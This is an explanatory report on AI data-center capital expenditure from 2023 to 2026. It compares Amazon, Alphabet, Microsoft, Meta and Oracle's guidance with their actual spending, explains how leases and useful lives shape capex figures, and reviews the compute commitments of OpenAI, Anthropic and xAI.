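# AI data-center capital expenditure from 2023 to 2026 against earlier projections

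## What capital expenditure figures count

AI data-center capital expenditure is what companies spend on the buildings, servers and chips that train and run artificial intelligence systems. A few companies account for most of it: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, known as the "big four", or the "big five" when the database and cloud company Oracle is included. The industry calls such companies hyperscalers because they run data centers on the largest scale. In 2023 hyperscalers spent $154 billion on capital projects of all kinds, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. For 2026 the big four alone expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of their spending. Most of the forecasts that analysts, research firms and AI researchers published during this period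 were too low.

How far earlier projections fell short depends partly on what the spending figures include. Published totals for 2026 differ by more than $200 billion, mostly because they cover different companies, treat leases differently or start the year in different months.

### Cash at once, profit over years

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years. Accountants record it separately from running costs such as wages and electricity, which reduce profit in the year they arise. When a company buys a server outright, it pays the full price at about the time of purchase but deducts only part of it from profit each year over the period it expects to use the server. The yearly deduction is called depreciation, and the period is the asset's useful life.

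Alphabet's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, the vast majority of it on technical infrastructure. According to the company's breakdown, quoted by Fitzgerald, about 65% of the infrastructure money went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and 35% on data centers, which have lives of seven to 40 years. If the whole sum was infrastructure and each part loses value evenly, the servers and networking equipment, about $33.4 billion, would reduce profit by $5.6 billion a year. The data centers, about $18 billion, would reduce it by another $0.7 billion a year if they last 25 years on average. Purchases that cost Alphabet $51.4 billion in cash within three months would then reduce a full year's profit by about $6.3 billion. Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus cash capex, therefore drops long before profit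 does.

Useful lives are estimates, and profit is sensitive to them. If Alphabet's servers lasted three years, the yearly charge for them would double to $11.1 billion. Some investors, including Michael Burry, argue that three to four years is more realistic for AI hardware than the five to six that hyperscalers assume. The financial data company FactSet (2026) favors the longer estimates for now because Nvidia chips launched three to six years ago still rent and resell at good prices, though it acknowledges that a shortage of computing capacity is helping to keep those prices up. The assumption also matters more than it used to because processors and servers are a growing share of hyperscaler capex, which FactSet expects to reach about 60% in 2026, up from 43% in 2022.

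Useful life affects when a company deducts a server's cost from profit, but not how much capex it reports for the server. For leased buildings, useful life can affect capex as well.

### Leases, and what each company includes

A company that needs a data center can lease one instead of building it. US accounting rules divide leases into finance leases and operating leases. A finance lease is a long lease that the rules treat much like a purchase paid for with debt, and some companies add the value of the leased asset to their capex. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and stays out of capex. One test is whether the lease runs for most of the asset's useful life.

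A change Microsoft made in July 2026 shows how much this test can affect capex figures. The company lengthened the useful lives of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases. The change lowered its expected capex for the calendar year from $190 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud just hit a new milestone*) to about $175 billion, although Microsoft (2026) told investors that its investment plans had not otherwise changed. In October Microsoft lowered the figure again, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The accounting change was therefore responsible for $15 billion of the $20 billion total reduction.

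The other companies draw the line elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI went through the definitions behind the figures on their earnings calls:

- Microsoft counts new finance leases at full value, and also equipment that it has received but not yet paid for.
- Meta counts the principal payments on its finance leases, so a lease enters its capex bit by bit as Meta pays it off.
- Alphabet and Oracle count only cash paid for property and equipment.

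Amazon forecasts its "cash CapEx", while Fitzgerald adds its finance leases when tallying what it spent.

Microsoft reported capex of $34.9 billion for July to September 2025. This included $19.4 billion of cash purchases and $11.1 billion of finance leases. The remaining $4.4 billion was mostly goods that had arrived before payment was due. On Alphabet's definition, Microsoft would have reported only the $19.4 billion. For the same quarter of 2026, AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* gives capex of $45.2 billion, with $39.4 billion in cash purchases and $7.4 billion in finance leases. These parts exceed the total, presumably because Microsoft was paying for equipment it had counted earlier. Microsoft's capex therefore grew by 30% over the year on its own definition and by 103% in cash. Part of that gap comes from the July change in useful lives, which removed leases from Microsoft's measure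 but did not affect cash purchases.

Epoch AI measures each company's capital expenditure from its regulatory filings by adding cash purchases to the full value of new finance leases. This is probably the best basis for comparing companies, but it excludes operating leases and may understate Meta's and Oracle's new finance leases, which Epoch has to infer from changes in their balance sheets.

During construction, some AI data centers add little to the capex of the companies that will use them, under any definition. Meta owns 20% of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will start paying to lease the finished buildings in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's 20% share will be included in its reported capex. Purchase commitments, which are signed obligations to buy equipment, energy or capacity later, also don't count as capex until the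 company takes delivery or pays.

The companies' fiscal years also differ. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta report by calendar year, but Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Microsoft's first quarter of fiscal 2027 was July to September 2026. Microsoft's quarters match calendar quarters but Oracle's do not, so Epoch assigns each Oracle quarter to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, it counts September to November 2025 as the last quarter of 2025. When spending grows this fast, moving the start of the year by six months changes the annual total substantially. FactSet expects the big five to spend more than $690 billion in cash over their 2026 fiscal years, and in the same article puts their guidance for calendar 2026 at close to $800 billion, including finance leases and prepayments by customers.

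### How much of it is for AI

All these figures are company-wide totals. Amazon spent $134.7 billion in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and $96.5 billion of that (72%) went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Most of the other $38 billion went to retail, including warehouses and trucks, and to a satellite network. Alphabet does not report a similar split, and its data centers serve Search, YouTube and ordinary cloud customers as well as AI.

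The most widely used estimate comes from the credit research firm CreditSights, which estimates that about 75% of hyperscaler capex in 2026 pays for AI infrastructure. Silicon Canals applied that share to the $725 billion midpoint of the big four's plans at the time and got roughly $540 billion. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) gives the same share, $450 billion out of $600 billion for the big five. Its figure is probably not independent, since $600 billion was also CreditSights' estimate of the total in late 2025.

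The companies do not disclose what share of their capital expenditure goes to AI, so outsiders cannot check the 75% figure. The line between AI and non-AI spending is also unclear, since Microsoft says its customers increasingly build products that use both kinds of infrastructure. A 75% share would leave about $180 billion of the big four's 2026 spending for everything else, slightly more than hyperscalers spent in total in 2023. By this rough test, 75% looks reasonable, but the true share could be several percentage points higher or lower.

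### Guidance, consensus and forecast error

Guidance is a company's public statement of what it expects to spend in a coming period. In January 2026 Meta expected capex of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, and in April Meta (2026) raised the range to $125 billion to $145 billion. It then raised only the bottom of the range, to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October, as Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reported. A revision is a change in a forecast for the same target year, and these three revisions raised the midpoint of Meta's range from $125 billion to $140 billion, or 12%.

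A consensus estimate is the average of the forecasts published by the Wall Street analysts who follow a company. The consensus for a group of companies is the sum of these averages. After third-quarter 2025 results, for example, Goldman Sachs put the consensus for the hyperscalers' 2026 capex at $527 billion, following another round of upward revisions. FactSet finds that analysts' estimates are close to the guidance companies have announced and change when it changes, so consensus and guidance are not independent.

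Forecast error measures how far a forecast missed:

forecast error = (actual spending − forecast spending) ÷ forecast spending × 100%

Microsoft expected to spend $30 billion in July to September 2025, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), and spent $34.9 billion. The error is 4.9 ÷ 30, or +16%, where a plus sign means the forecast was too low. A year later, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion after forecasting more than $50 billion, an error of about −10%.

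The error formula works only if the projected and actual figures count the same things. A correct prediction in spring 2026 that Microsoft would carry out its $190 billion plan would have looked $15 billion too high after the July change in useful lives. That is an error of −8%, even though what Microsoft was building had not changed.

### Why the totals for one year disagree

Two totals for 2025 are in common use, $416 billion and nearly $500 billion. The lower total, from Platformonomics, includes finance leases and covers the big four: Amazon ($134.7 billion), Microsoft ($118 billion), Alphabet ($91.5 billion) and Meta ($72.2 billion). The higher total, from Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, nearing half a trillion dollars*, covers the big five and uses Epoch's own measure.

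A third source helps explain the gap between these figures. In February 2026, CreditSights analysts Chalfin and Pugh forecast in *Tech* (2026) that the big five would spend about $750 billion that year, up about $300 billion from 2025. That implies about $450 billion for 2025, in which case Oracle would explain about $35 billion of the gap. The remaining $40 billion or so probably comes from leases. Epoch counts a new finance lease in full when it begins, whereas Meta's $72.2 billion includes only the year's repayments and Oracle's own figure includes no leases.

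The totals for 2026 lie further apart, and all of them are still forecasts. The range of $720 billion to $740 billion is the sum of the October guidance from the big four, each of which defines capital expenditure in its own way. Epoch AI reached $770 billion by extrapolating the big five's spending growth since 2023. The market research firm TrendForce forecasts much more, most recently $957 billion, because it counts the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu as well as the big five.

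Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) gives the total in TrendForce's August edition as $886.7 billion, with nearly 90% from the five North American companies. That is a little under $800 billion for the big five, in line with FactSet, and about $90 billion for the Chinese four. Subtracting the big four's July guidance of $720 billion to $745 billion from the big five's share leaves $50 billion to $80 billion for Oracle and for differences in definition. Oracle and the Chinese four therefore explain most of the gap between the big four's guidance and $957 billion. The rest is harder to explain, but TrendForce may expect some companies to spend more than they have announced.

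| Total | Companies | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $416 billion, 2025 | Big four | Actual capex with finance leases | Platformonomics |
| Nearly $500 billion, 2025 | Big five | Cash purchases plus new finance leases | Epoch AI |
| $720–740 billion, 2026 | Big four | October guidance, each company's own definition | Fitzgerald |
| $770 billion, 2026 | Big five | Past growth carried forward, Epoch's measure | Epoch AI |
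| Close to $800 billion, 2026 | Big five | July guidance with finance leases and customer prepayments | FactSet |
| $886.7 billion, 2026 | Big five and four Chinese companies | TrendForce's August forecast | Evertiq |

Growth rates also depend on what each year's figure includes. TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026) lists Microsoft's planned $190 billion as growth of about 130%. That implies a 2025 base of $83 billion, far below the $118 billion Microsoft spent including leases and unpaid equipment. TrendForce seems to have compared a 2026 figure that includes leases with a 2025 figure that excludes them. When both figures include leases, the planned increase was 61%.

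## What Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned and spent, 2022 to 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $154 billion in 2023, $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, including finance leases. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent more than $515 billion. Their combined spending was flat or slightly down in 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and began to grow steeply only in 2024.

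Platformonomics gives each company's 2025 spending and most of the growth rates for the previous two years. Most of the earlier figures in the table below are calculated from these. Amazon's 2023 figure is instead what it paid for property and equipment that year, and its 2026 figure is Fitzgerald's total minus the figures for the other three companies.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
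|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $53 billion | $84 billion (+58%) | $134.7 billion (+61%) | about $179 billion |
| Alphabet | $32 billion | $53 billion (+63%) | $91.5 billion (+74%) | $132 billion |
| Microsoft | $41 billion | $76 billion (+83%) | $118 billion (+56%) | $118 billion |
| Meta | $28 billion | $39 billion (+40%) | $72.2 billion (+84%) | $86 billion |
| Big four | $154 billion | $251 billion (+63%) | $416 billion (+66%) | over $515 billion |

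### Cuts at Meta and Amazon in 2023

Amazon's purchases of property and equipment fell from about $64 billion in 2022 to $53 billion in 2023. The cuts extended to its cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), where Platformonomics calls the decline unprecedented. Meta's spending fell from $32 billion to $28 billion, and Alphabet's stayed at about $32 billion. Only Microsoft, which as OpenAI's partner saw the demand for ChatGPT before the others did, raised its spending, by 45%, from about $28 billion to $41 billion. Its $13 billion increase almost offset the $15 billion that Amazon and Meta cut.

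Meta lowered its forecast for 2023 four times. In October 2022 it expected to spend $34–39 billion. It cut the range to $34–37 billion in November, then to $30–33 billion in February 2023, $27–30 billion in July and $27–29 billion in October. It spent $28 billion, 23% below the midpoint of the first range.

Meta built less while it changed to a new data center design that could run AI as well as its other work. At Alphabet, according to Platformonomics, Google needed more than a year after ChatGPT's release before its installation of new equipment sped up noticeably, even though it already had data centers around the world and an experienced purchasing operation. Spending in 2023 was therefore not a sign of doubt about AI, and it was a poor guide to what the companies had decided to do in response to ChatGPT. But a forecast based on their accounts at the end of that year would have relied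 on two years of level spending.

### Growth at all four from 2024

The four companies' combined spending rose by $97 billion in 2024, with Microsoft contributing the most, $34 billion. Spending rose by another $165 billion in 2025. Amazon contributed the most that year, $51 billion, nearly all of it at AWS. After cutting its spending in 2023, AWS doubled it in 2024 and raised it by 81% in 2025.

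Meta had the slowest spending growth of the four companies in 2024 and the fastest in 2025. Microsoft was the only one whose growth slowed, after it paused some data center projects in late 2024 and early 2025, but it still spent 56% more in 2025 than in 2024.

All four spent a record share of their revenue on capex in 2025, with Meta at 44% and Microsoft at 39%. According to Platformonomics' running total, the four companies took 25 years to spend their first trillion dollars on capex and reached $1.6 trillion a year later. By September 2026 the total was above $2 trillion, and they had spent about a quarter of that in the first nine months of 2026.

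### First guidance against final spending

The next table lists each company's first numerical guidance for each year, the later changes and the outcome. Errors are relative to the midpoint of the first range. For 2026, which is not over, the last column shows how far the company had revised its figure by October.

| Year | Company | First guidance | Later changes | Spent | Error or revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
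| 2023 | Amazon | No number at the start of the year | Slightly over $50bn (Jul) | $53bn | – |
| 2023 | Alphabet | No number | – | $32bn | – |
| 2023 | Microsoft | No calendar-year number | – | $41bn | – |
| 2023 | Meta | $34–39bn (Oct 2022) | $34–37bn (Nov 2022), $30–33bn (Feb), $27–30bn (Jul), $27–29bn (Oct) | $28bn | −23% |
| 2024 | Amazon | No number at the start of the year | About $75bn (Oct) | $84bn with leases | – |
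| 2024 | Alphabet | No number | – | $53bn | – |
| 2024 | Microsoft | No calendar-year number | – | $76bn | – |
| 2024 | Meta | $30–35bn (Oct 2023) | $30–37bn (Feb), $35–40bn (Apr), $37–40bn (Jul), $38–40bn (Oct) | $39bn | +21% |
| 2025 | Amazon | About $105bn (Feb) | $118bn (Jul), $125bn (Oct) | $128bn in cash | +22% |
| 2025 | Alphabet | $75bn (Feb) | $85bn (Jul), $91–93bn (Oct) | $91.5bn | +22% |
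| 2025 | Microsoft | No calendar-year number | – | $118bn | – |
| 2025 | Meta | $60–65bn (Jan) | $64–72bn (Apr), $66–72bn (Jul), $70–72bn (Oct) | $72.2bn | +16% |
| 2026 | Amazon | $200bn (Feb) | $220bn (Jul) | Year not over | +10% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | $175–185bn (Feb) | $180–190bn (Apr), $195–205bn (Jul) | Year not over | +11% |
| 2026 | Microsoft | $190bn (Apr) | $175bn (Jul), $170bn (Oct) | Year not over | −11% |
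| 2026 | Meta | $115–135bn (Jan) | $125–145bn (Apr), $130–145bn (Jul), $135–145bn (Oct) | Year not over | +12% |

Only Meta gave a spending range in advance for all four years. For 2024, Alphabet told investors to expect notably more spending than in 2023, and Amazon told them to expect an increase, but neither began the year with a number. So there is no guidance for the group as a whole to test for 2023 or 2024. Meta spent far less than its first forecast in 2023 and far more in 2024, which is at least some evidence that first guidance is not systematically low.

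In 2025, three of the four companies gave early figures. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in February that the $26.3 billion the company had spent in the previous quarter was a reasonable guide to the year's rate, which implies about $105 billion for the year. Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* (2025) reported that Amazon raised the figure to $118 billion and then to $125 billion. Amazon spent $128 billion, 22% more than the February figure. Both figures use Amazon's cash measure. Comparing the February figure with the $134.7 billion that includes finance leases would mix two measures and inflate the error to 28%.

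The first 2025 guidance from Amazon, Alphabet and Meta totaled about $243 billion at the midpoints, but the three spent $292 billion, or 20% more. Spending exceeded their July guidance by only 7%. In October, Alphabet forecast $91 billion to $93 billion on its *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), and Meta (2025) raised the bottom of its range from $66 billion to $70 billion. The three companies' combined guidance was then within about 1% of what they spent. No company lowered its 2025 guidance.

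The midpoints for the same three companies added up to $505 billion at the start of 2026 and $560 billion by October. That increase is smaller than the one at the same stage of 2025 in percentage terms (11% against 19%) but larger in dollars ($55 billion against $46 billion). Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy attributed Amazon's entire $20 billion increase to higher memory costs. Without that $20 billion, the three companies raised their plans by about 7%.

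The companies' first guidance for 2026 therefore looks likely to be more accurate than their first guidance for 2025. They may have learned from a year of overruns, or equipment shortages may have kept them from spending more; the figures are consistent with both.

### Microsoft's fiscal years

Those sums exclude Microsoft because it did not forecast spending for a full calendar year until April 2026. It gives a figure for the next quarter and says whether spending will rise or fall over the fiscal year.

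Microsoft's capex was $34.9 billion, $37.5 billion, $31.9 billion and $41 billion in the four quarters of fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026), for a total of $145.3 billion. That is about $27 billion more than its calendar 2025 total of $118 billion, although both periods include July to December 2025.

Mixing fiscal and calendar years produces large errors unrelated to forecasting. In January 2025 Microsoft announced that it would invest about $80 billion in AI data centers in fiscal 2025, which ended that June. Its total capex for that fiscal year was about $88 billion. Comparing the plan with the $118 billion it spent in calendar 2025 instead makes spending appear 48% above plan. Even the fiscal-year comparison is loose, since the $88 billion includes spending on things other than AI data centers.

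Microsoft's quarterly capex guidance has varied in accuracy. In April 2026 it expected to spend over $40 billion in the following quarter and spent $41 billion. But it spent 16% more than expected in July to September 2025 and about 10% less in the same months of 2026, so misses of 10% to 15% seem normal even three months ahead. This is partly because Microsoft counts a finance lease in capex all at once, so one large data center starting a few weeks early or late can move billions of dollars between quarters.

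### How the 2026 total grew, and then slipped

The first round of guidance came with the results for the last quarter of 2025. Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion, and listed AI, chips, robotics and satellites among the reasons. Alphabet gave a range of $175 billion to $185 billion on its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*. Meta expected $115 billion to $135 billion, with the increase going to its core business and to its Superintelligence Labs, which develop its most advanced AI.

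These three plans totaled between $490 billion and $520 billion. The widely quoted total of more than $640 billion for the big four includes Fitzgerald's own estimate of at least $140 billion for Microsoft. That estimate, which was not Microsoft's guidance, turned out to be the least accurate part of the total.

In April Microsoft (2026) told investors to expect capital spending of roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026, about $25 billion of it from higher component prices. In the same round of results, Alphabet raised both ends of its range by $5 billion, Meta raised both ends by $10 billion, and Amazon stayed at $200 billion. The four companies' own figures then totaled $695–725 billion. The midpoint of the total had risen by about $65 billion since February, and $50 billion of that came from replacing an outside estimate of Microsoft's spending with Microsoft's own figure.

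On the April call, Karl Keirstead, a UBS analyst, pointed out that the plan would require Microsoft to spend about $120 billion in the second half of the year, and asked whether it could get enough components. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said she felt good about it. She explained that much of the increase was for processors and storage, which Microsoft can install faster than it can put up buildings.

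The largest increases came in July. Amazon raised its figure to $220 billion. Alphabet raised its range to $195–205 billion, with about 60% for servers, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Meta (2026) raised the bottom of its range to $130 billion. Microsoft lowered its figure to $175 billion, only because its change in useful lives moved future leases out of capex. The four companies' figures totaled $720–745 billion, and the midpoint was $22.5 billion higher than in April. Under Microsoft's old definition, it would have been $37.5 billion higher.

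In October the four companies' planned total fell for the first time that year, to $720–740 billion, with the top of the range down $5 billion and the bottom unchanged. Meta raised the bottom of its own range by another $5 billion, to $135 billion. Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, to about $170 billion, because some computing capacity it had expected from other companies would arrive late.

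This time Microsoft did lower its 2026 capex forecast, to $170 billion, because some contracts for AI computing slipped into the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft still wanted the computing power. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said, as quoted in Herrera's *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026). The suppliers are probably "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Microsoft presumably counts their contracts in capex as finance leases, since a late delivery would not otherwise have changed the forecast.

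One such supplier, IREN, postponed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January 2027, citing a customer's design revision and supplier scheduling. IREN did not name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked IREN for a networking upgrade that moved the start of some services to January or February, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). If so, Microsoft's own requests caused some of the delay.

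Most of the $5 billion will probably appear in 2027, but some may not. Bloomberg and CNBC reported in early November that Microsoft was reviewing its arrangements with neoclouds and might stop using some of them.

### Record spending in the third quarter of 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $210 billion from July to September 2026, 22% more than in the previous quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. The three-month total was equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024. Each company spent more than in any previous quarter.

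| Company | July–September 2026 | Change from a year earlier | Left for the fourth quarter under October guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | about $45 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $63–73 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +30% | about $52 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $49–59 billion |
| Big four | $210 billion | +84% | about $210–230 billion |

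Amazon's figure includes finance leases. In cash, it spent $75.9 billion, up from $53.1 billion in the previous quarter, according to 陆 (2026), *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出"吓坏"华尔街*. AWS spent $51.1 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. The July accounting change lowers Microsoft's growth rate.

The last column of the table shows what each company would have to spend in the fourth quarter to meet its guidance for the year. The group as a whole would need only to match its third-quarter spending or slightly exceed it, which looks manageable. The individual figures look odd, because Alphabet would have to raise its quarterly spending by 23% to 42% and Meta by 41% to 70%, while Amazon would have to cut its spending by about 40%.

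Amazon kept its 2026 forecast of about $220 billion after the third quarter, so it may expect spending to fall in the fourth quarter after unusually heavy payments in the third. Its record suggests that the forecast is more likely to be low than high. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) reported that Amazon had spent $89.9 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and expected to spend about $125 billion for the year. That left about $35 billion for the fourth quarter, and Amazon spent $38 billion. Another $3 billion miss would matter little in 2026, but if Amazon spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year would be about $250 billion, $30 billion more than forecast.

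Meta could easily miss in the other direction, because it has to increase its spending so much in three months. The two errors would partly cancel out. If October guidance is as accurate as it was in 2025, the four companies will spend roughly $730 billion in 2026, about 75% more than in 2025, although the definitions do not quite match.

### What the companies said about 2027

None of the four had put a number on calendar 2027 by the end of October 2026. What they offered were descriptions.

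Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026. Jassy believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and said in July that Amazon would still be short of capacity in 2027. When an analyst asked in October about the cost of growing that fast, he conceded that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years but said Amazon could fund the plan. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months had been minus $42.4 billion, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026).

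Alphabet first mentioned a further capex increase for 2027 in April, and in October it still expected capex to "increase significantly". At the end of September it had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus another $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. These commitments make it hard for Alphabet to change its plans, but they do not translate into a capex figure for 2027 because they run over several years and include energy and inventory that will never count as capex.

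Microsoft said in July that capex would grow in fiscal 2027, which ends in June 2027. In October it said it expected growth to speed up in the second half of that year as the late capacity arrived. It also expects free cash flow to stay positive for the fiscal year. Hood has stressed that Microsoft could still postpone much of the spending. About three-quarters of the latest quarter's capex went on processors with fairly short lead times, so Microsoft can order fewer of them if demand weakens. Buildings are a smaller part of the cost, and she said their timing was flexible too.

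In the October comments that Fitzgerald quotes, Meta said that Muse, its family of AI models, needs a great deal of computing power for now, but that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. That could lower or raise capex, because Meta would need less equipment for a given amount of use, but cheaper models usually attract more use.

The companies described their 2026 plans in similar terms a year earlier. In October 2025 Amazon said only that its capex would increase in 2026, and it now plans to spend 72% more in cash than in 2025. Alphabet forecast a significant increase, and its plan has since grown to more than double its 2025 spending. Meta expected its spending to grow by notably more dollars than in 2025, when it grew by $33 billion, and the midpoint of its current range implies growth of about $68 billion. All three correctly forecast an increase,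 but readers could not have told from this guidance that spending at two of the three would roughly double.

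## What Oracle and the AI laboratories announced and built

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent AI laboratories, have announced spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but very little of it is capital expenditure because they rent most of their computing capacity from companies that own the buildings and chips. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

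### Contracts instead of yearly guidance

The big four's guidance covers a single year and can soon be checked against audited accounts. A laboratory's headline figure usually covers four to 20 years, and it can combine firm obligations with targets, options and other companies' money. Only a small part falls due in any one year, so it is too early to calculate a forecast error for most of these figures.

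AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investor newsletter's count of signed contracts for AI computing, puts OpenAI's at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. It counts contracts at face value, including some whose value is only an upper limit. OpenAI's contract with the neocloud CoreWeave, for example, is capped at $22.4 billion, which is not guaranteed revenue for CoreWeave, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*.

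Anthropic published its contract terms in October 2026, when it filed to go public. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. OpenAI has made no such filing, so outsiders must rely on its suppliers' accounts and on announcements. These don't show whether OpenAI could cancel $688 billion of its $730.4 billion in commitments.

### OpenAI's plans since Stargate

In January 2025 OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) announced a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in US data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". The $500 billion was not a forecast of OpenAI's own spending, because the company's shareholders also included Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, and SoftBank was responsible for the financing, as Data Center Dynamics reported.

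OpenAI itself made larger commitments later in 2025. It agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle and, in October, $250 billion from Microsoft. Its agreements with Amazon have since reached $138 billion. In November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

| Date | Total | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
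| January 2025 | $500 billion | Four years | Planned investment by Stargate and its partners |
| November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion | Eight years | OpenAI's commitments, according to Altman |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | To 2030 | OpenAI's target for compute |
| July 2026 | About $750 billion | To 2030 | OpenAI's forecast for compute, as reported in the press |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Compute and infrastructure, from a presentation for a computing deal |
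| November 2026 | $614 billion | To 2030 | An outside estimate from OpenAI's known contracts |

OpenAI presented the February 2026 target as a moderation. The target is less than half of Altman's total, mostly because it covers a shorter period. Altman's total works out at $175 billion a year. If the February target covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, it works out at $120 billion a year, about 30% less.

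The target then rose again within months. In *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, Hess (2026) described the increase as an attempt to give OpenAI's models an edge while computing power was scarce. The $856 billion in the July presentation is 43% above the February target. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) cautions that part of that gap may reflect different definitions, because the February figure covered compute and the July figure also covered "infrastructure".

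Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated in November that OpenAI's known contracts would cost $614 billion by 2030 if all of them ran to schedule, 杨 reported. That leaves about $240 billion of the July plan, or 28%, without a publicly known contract. Some of the difference may be data centers that OpenAI develops itself. It is putting $20 billion into one in Effingham County, Georgia, which could eventually cost more than $30 billion, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI上调云服务支出预测至7500亿美元，斥资300亿美元建数据中心*.

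OpenAI has spent much less so far. It reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If so, almost all the spending in both plans would come in the four years after 2026. The July plan would require roughly $800 billion over that period, or $200 billion a year, and the February target about $137 billion a year.

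Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, but in early 2026 this shrank to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The cut reduced OpenAI's funding but not the computing it planned to buy. By August, Nvidia was also offering up to $105 billion of backing for the first phase of an OpenAI site in Ohio.

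### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic's early announcements are a poor record of its plans. It announced a $30 billion agreement to use Microsoft's cloud in November 2025 but gave no figure for its April 2026 agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its share-sale filing is much more complete. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had committed to at least $54.6 billion of purchases. By June 2026, that minimum was about $265.6 billion, Global Data Center Hub reported. Leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion over the same six months. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion.

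These categories overlap, so adding them up gives the wrong total, and press accounts of the filing differed as a result. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, arrived at $542–567 billion, including $125–150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 that Anthropic left out of its table of commitments. In its amended filing of November 10, Anthropic gave a total of $900.9 billion, about half of it for leases that had not started by the end of September.

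The amended filing also included a rough payment timetable. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and expects $451.6 billion of the total to come due before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest spread over 2031 to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of about $22 billion. The $70.7 billion is about three times that rate and 8% of the $900.9 billion total.

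Anthropic reached $900.9 billion in commitments by continuing to sign contracts, partly because it had too little capacity, rather than by revising a forecast. The company acknowledged in the filing that it had underestimated its compute needs. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that it plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. A company that plans this way will usually run short of computing power, and estimates of its later commitments based on its early ones will usually be too low.

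### xAI within SpaceX

xAI, Elon Musk's AI laboratory, is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it mostly uses data centers of its own, so its spending on them is capex. S&P Global Ratings counts SpaceX as a hyperscaler alongside the big five and expects all six to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*.

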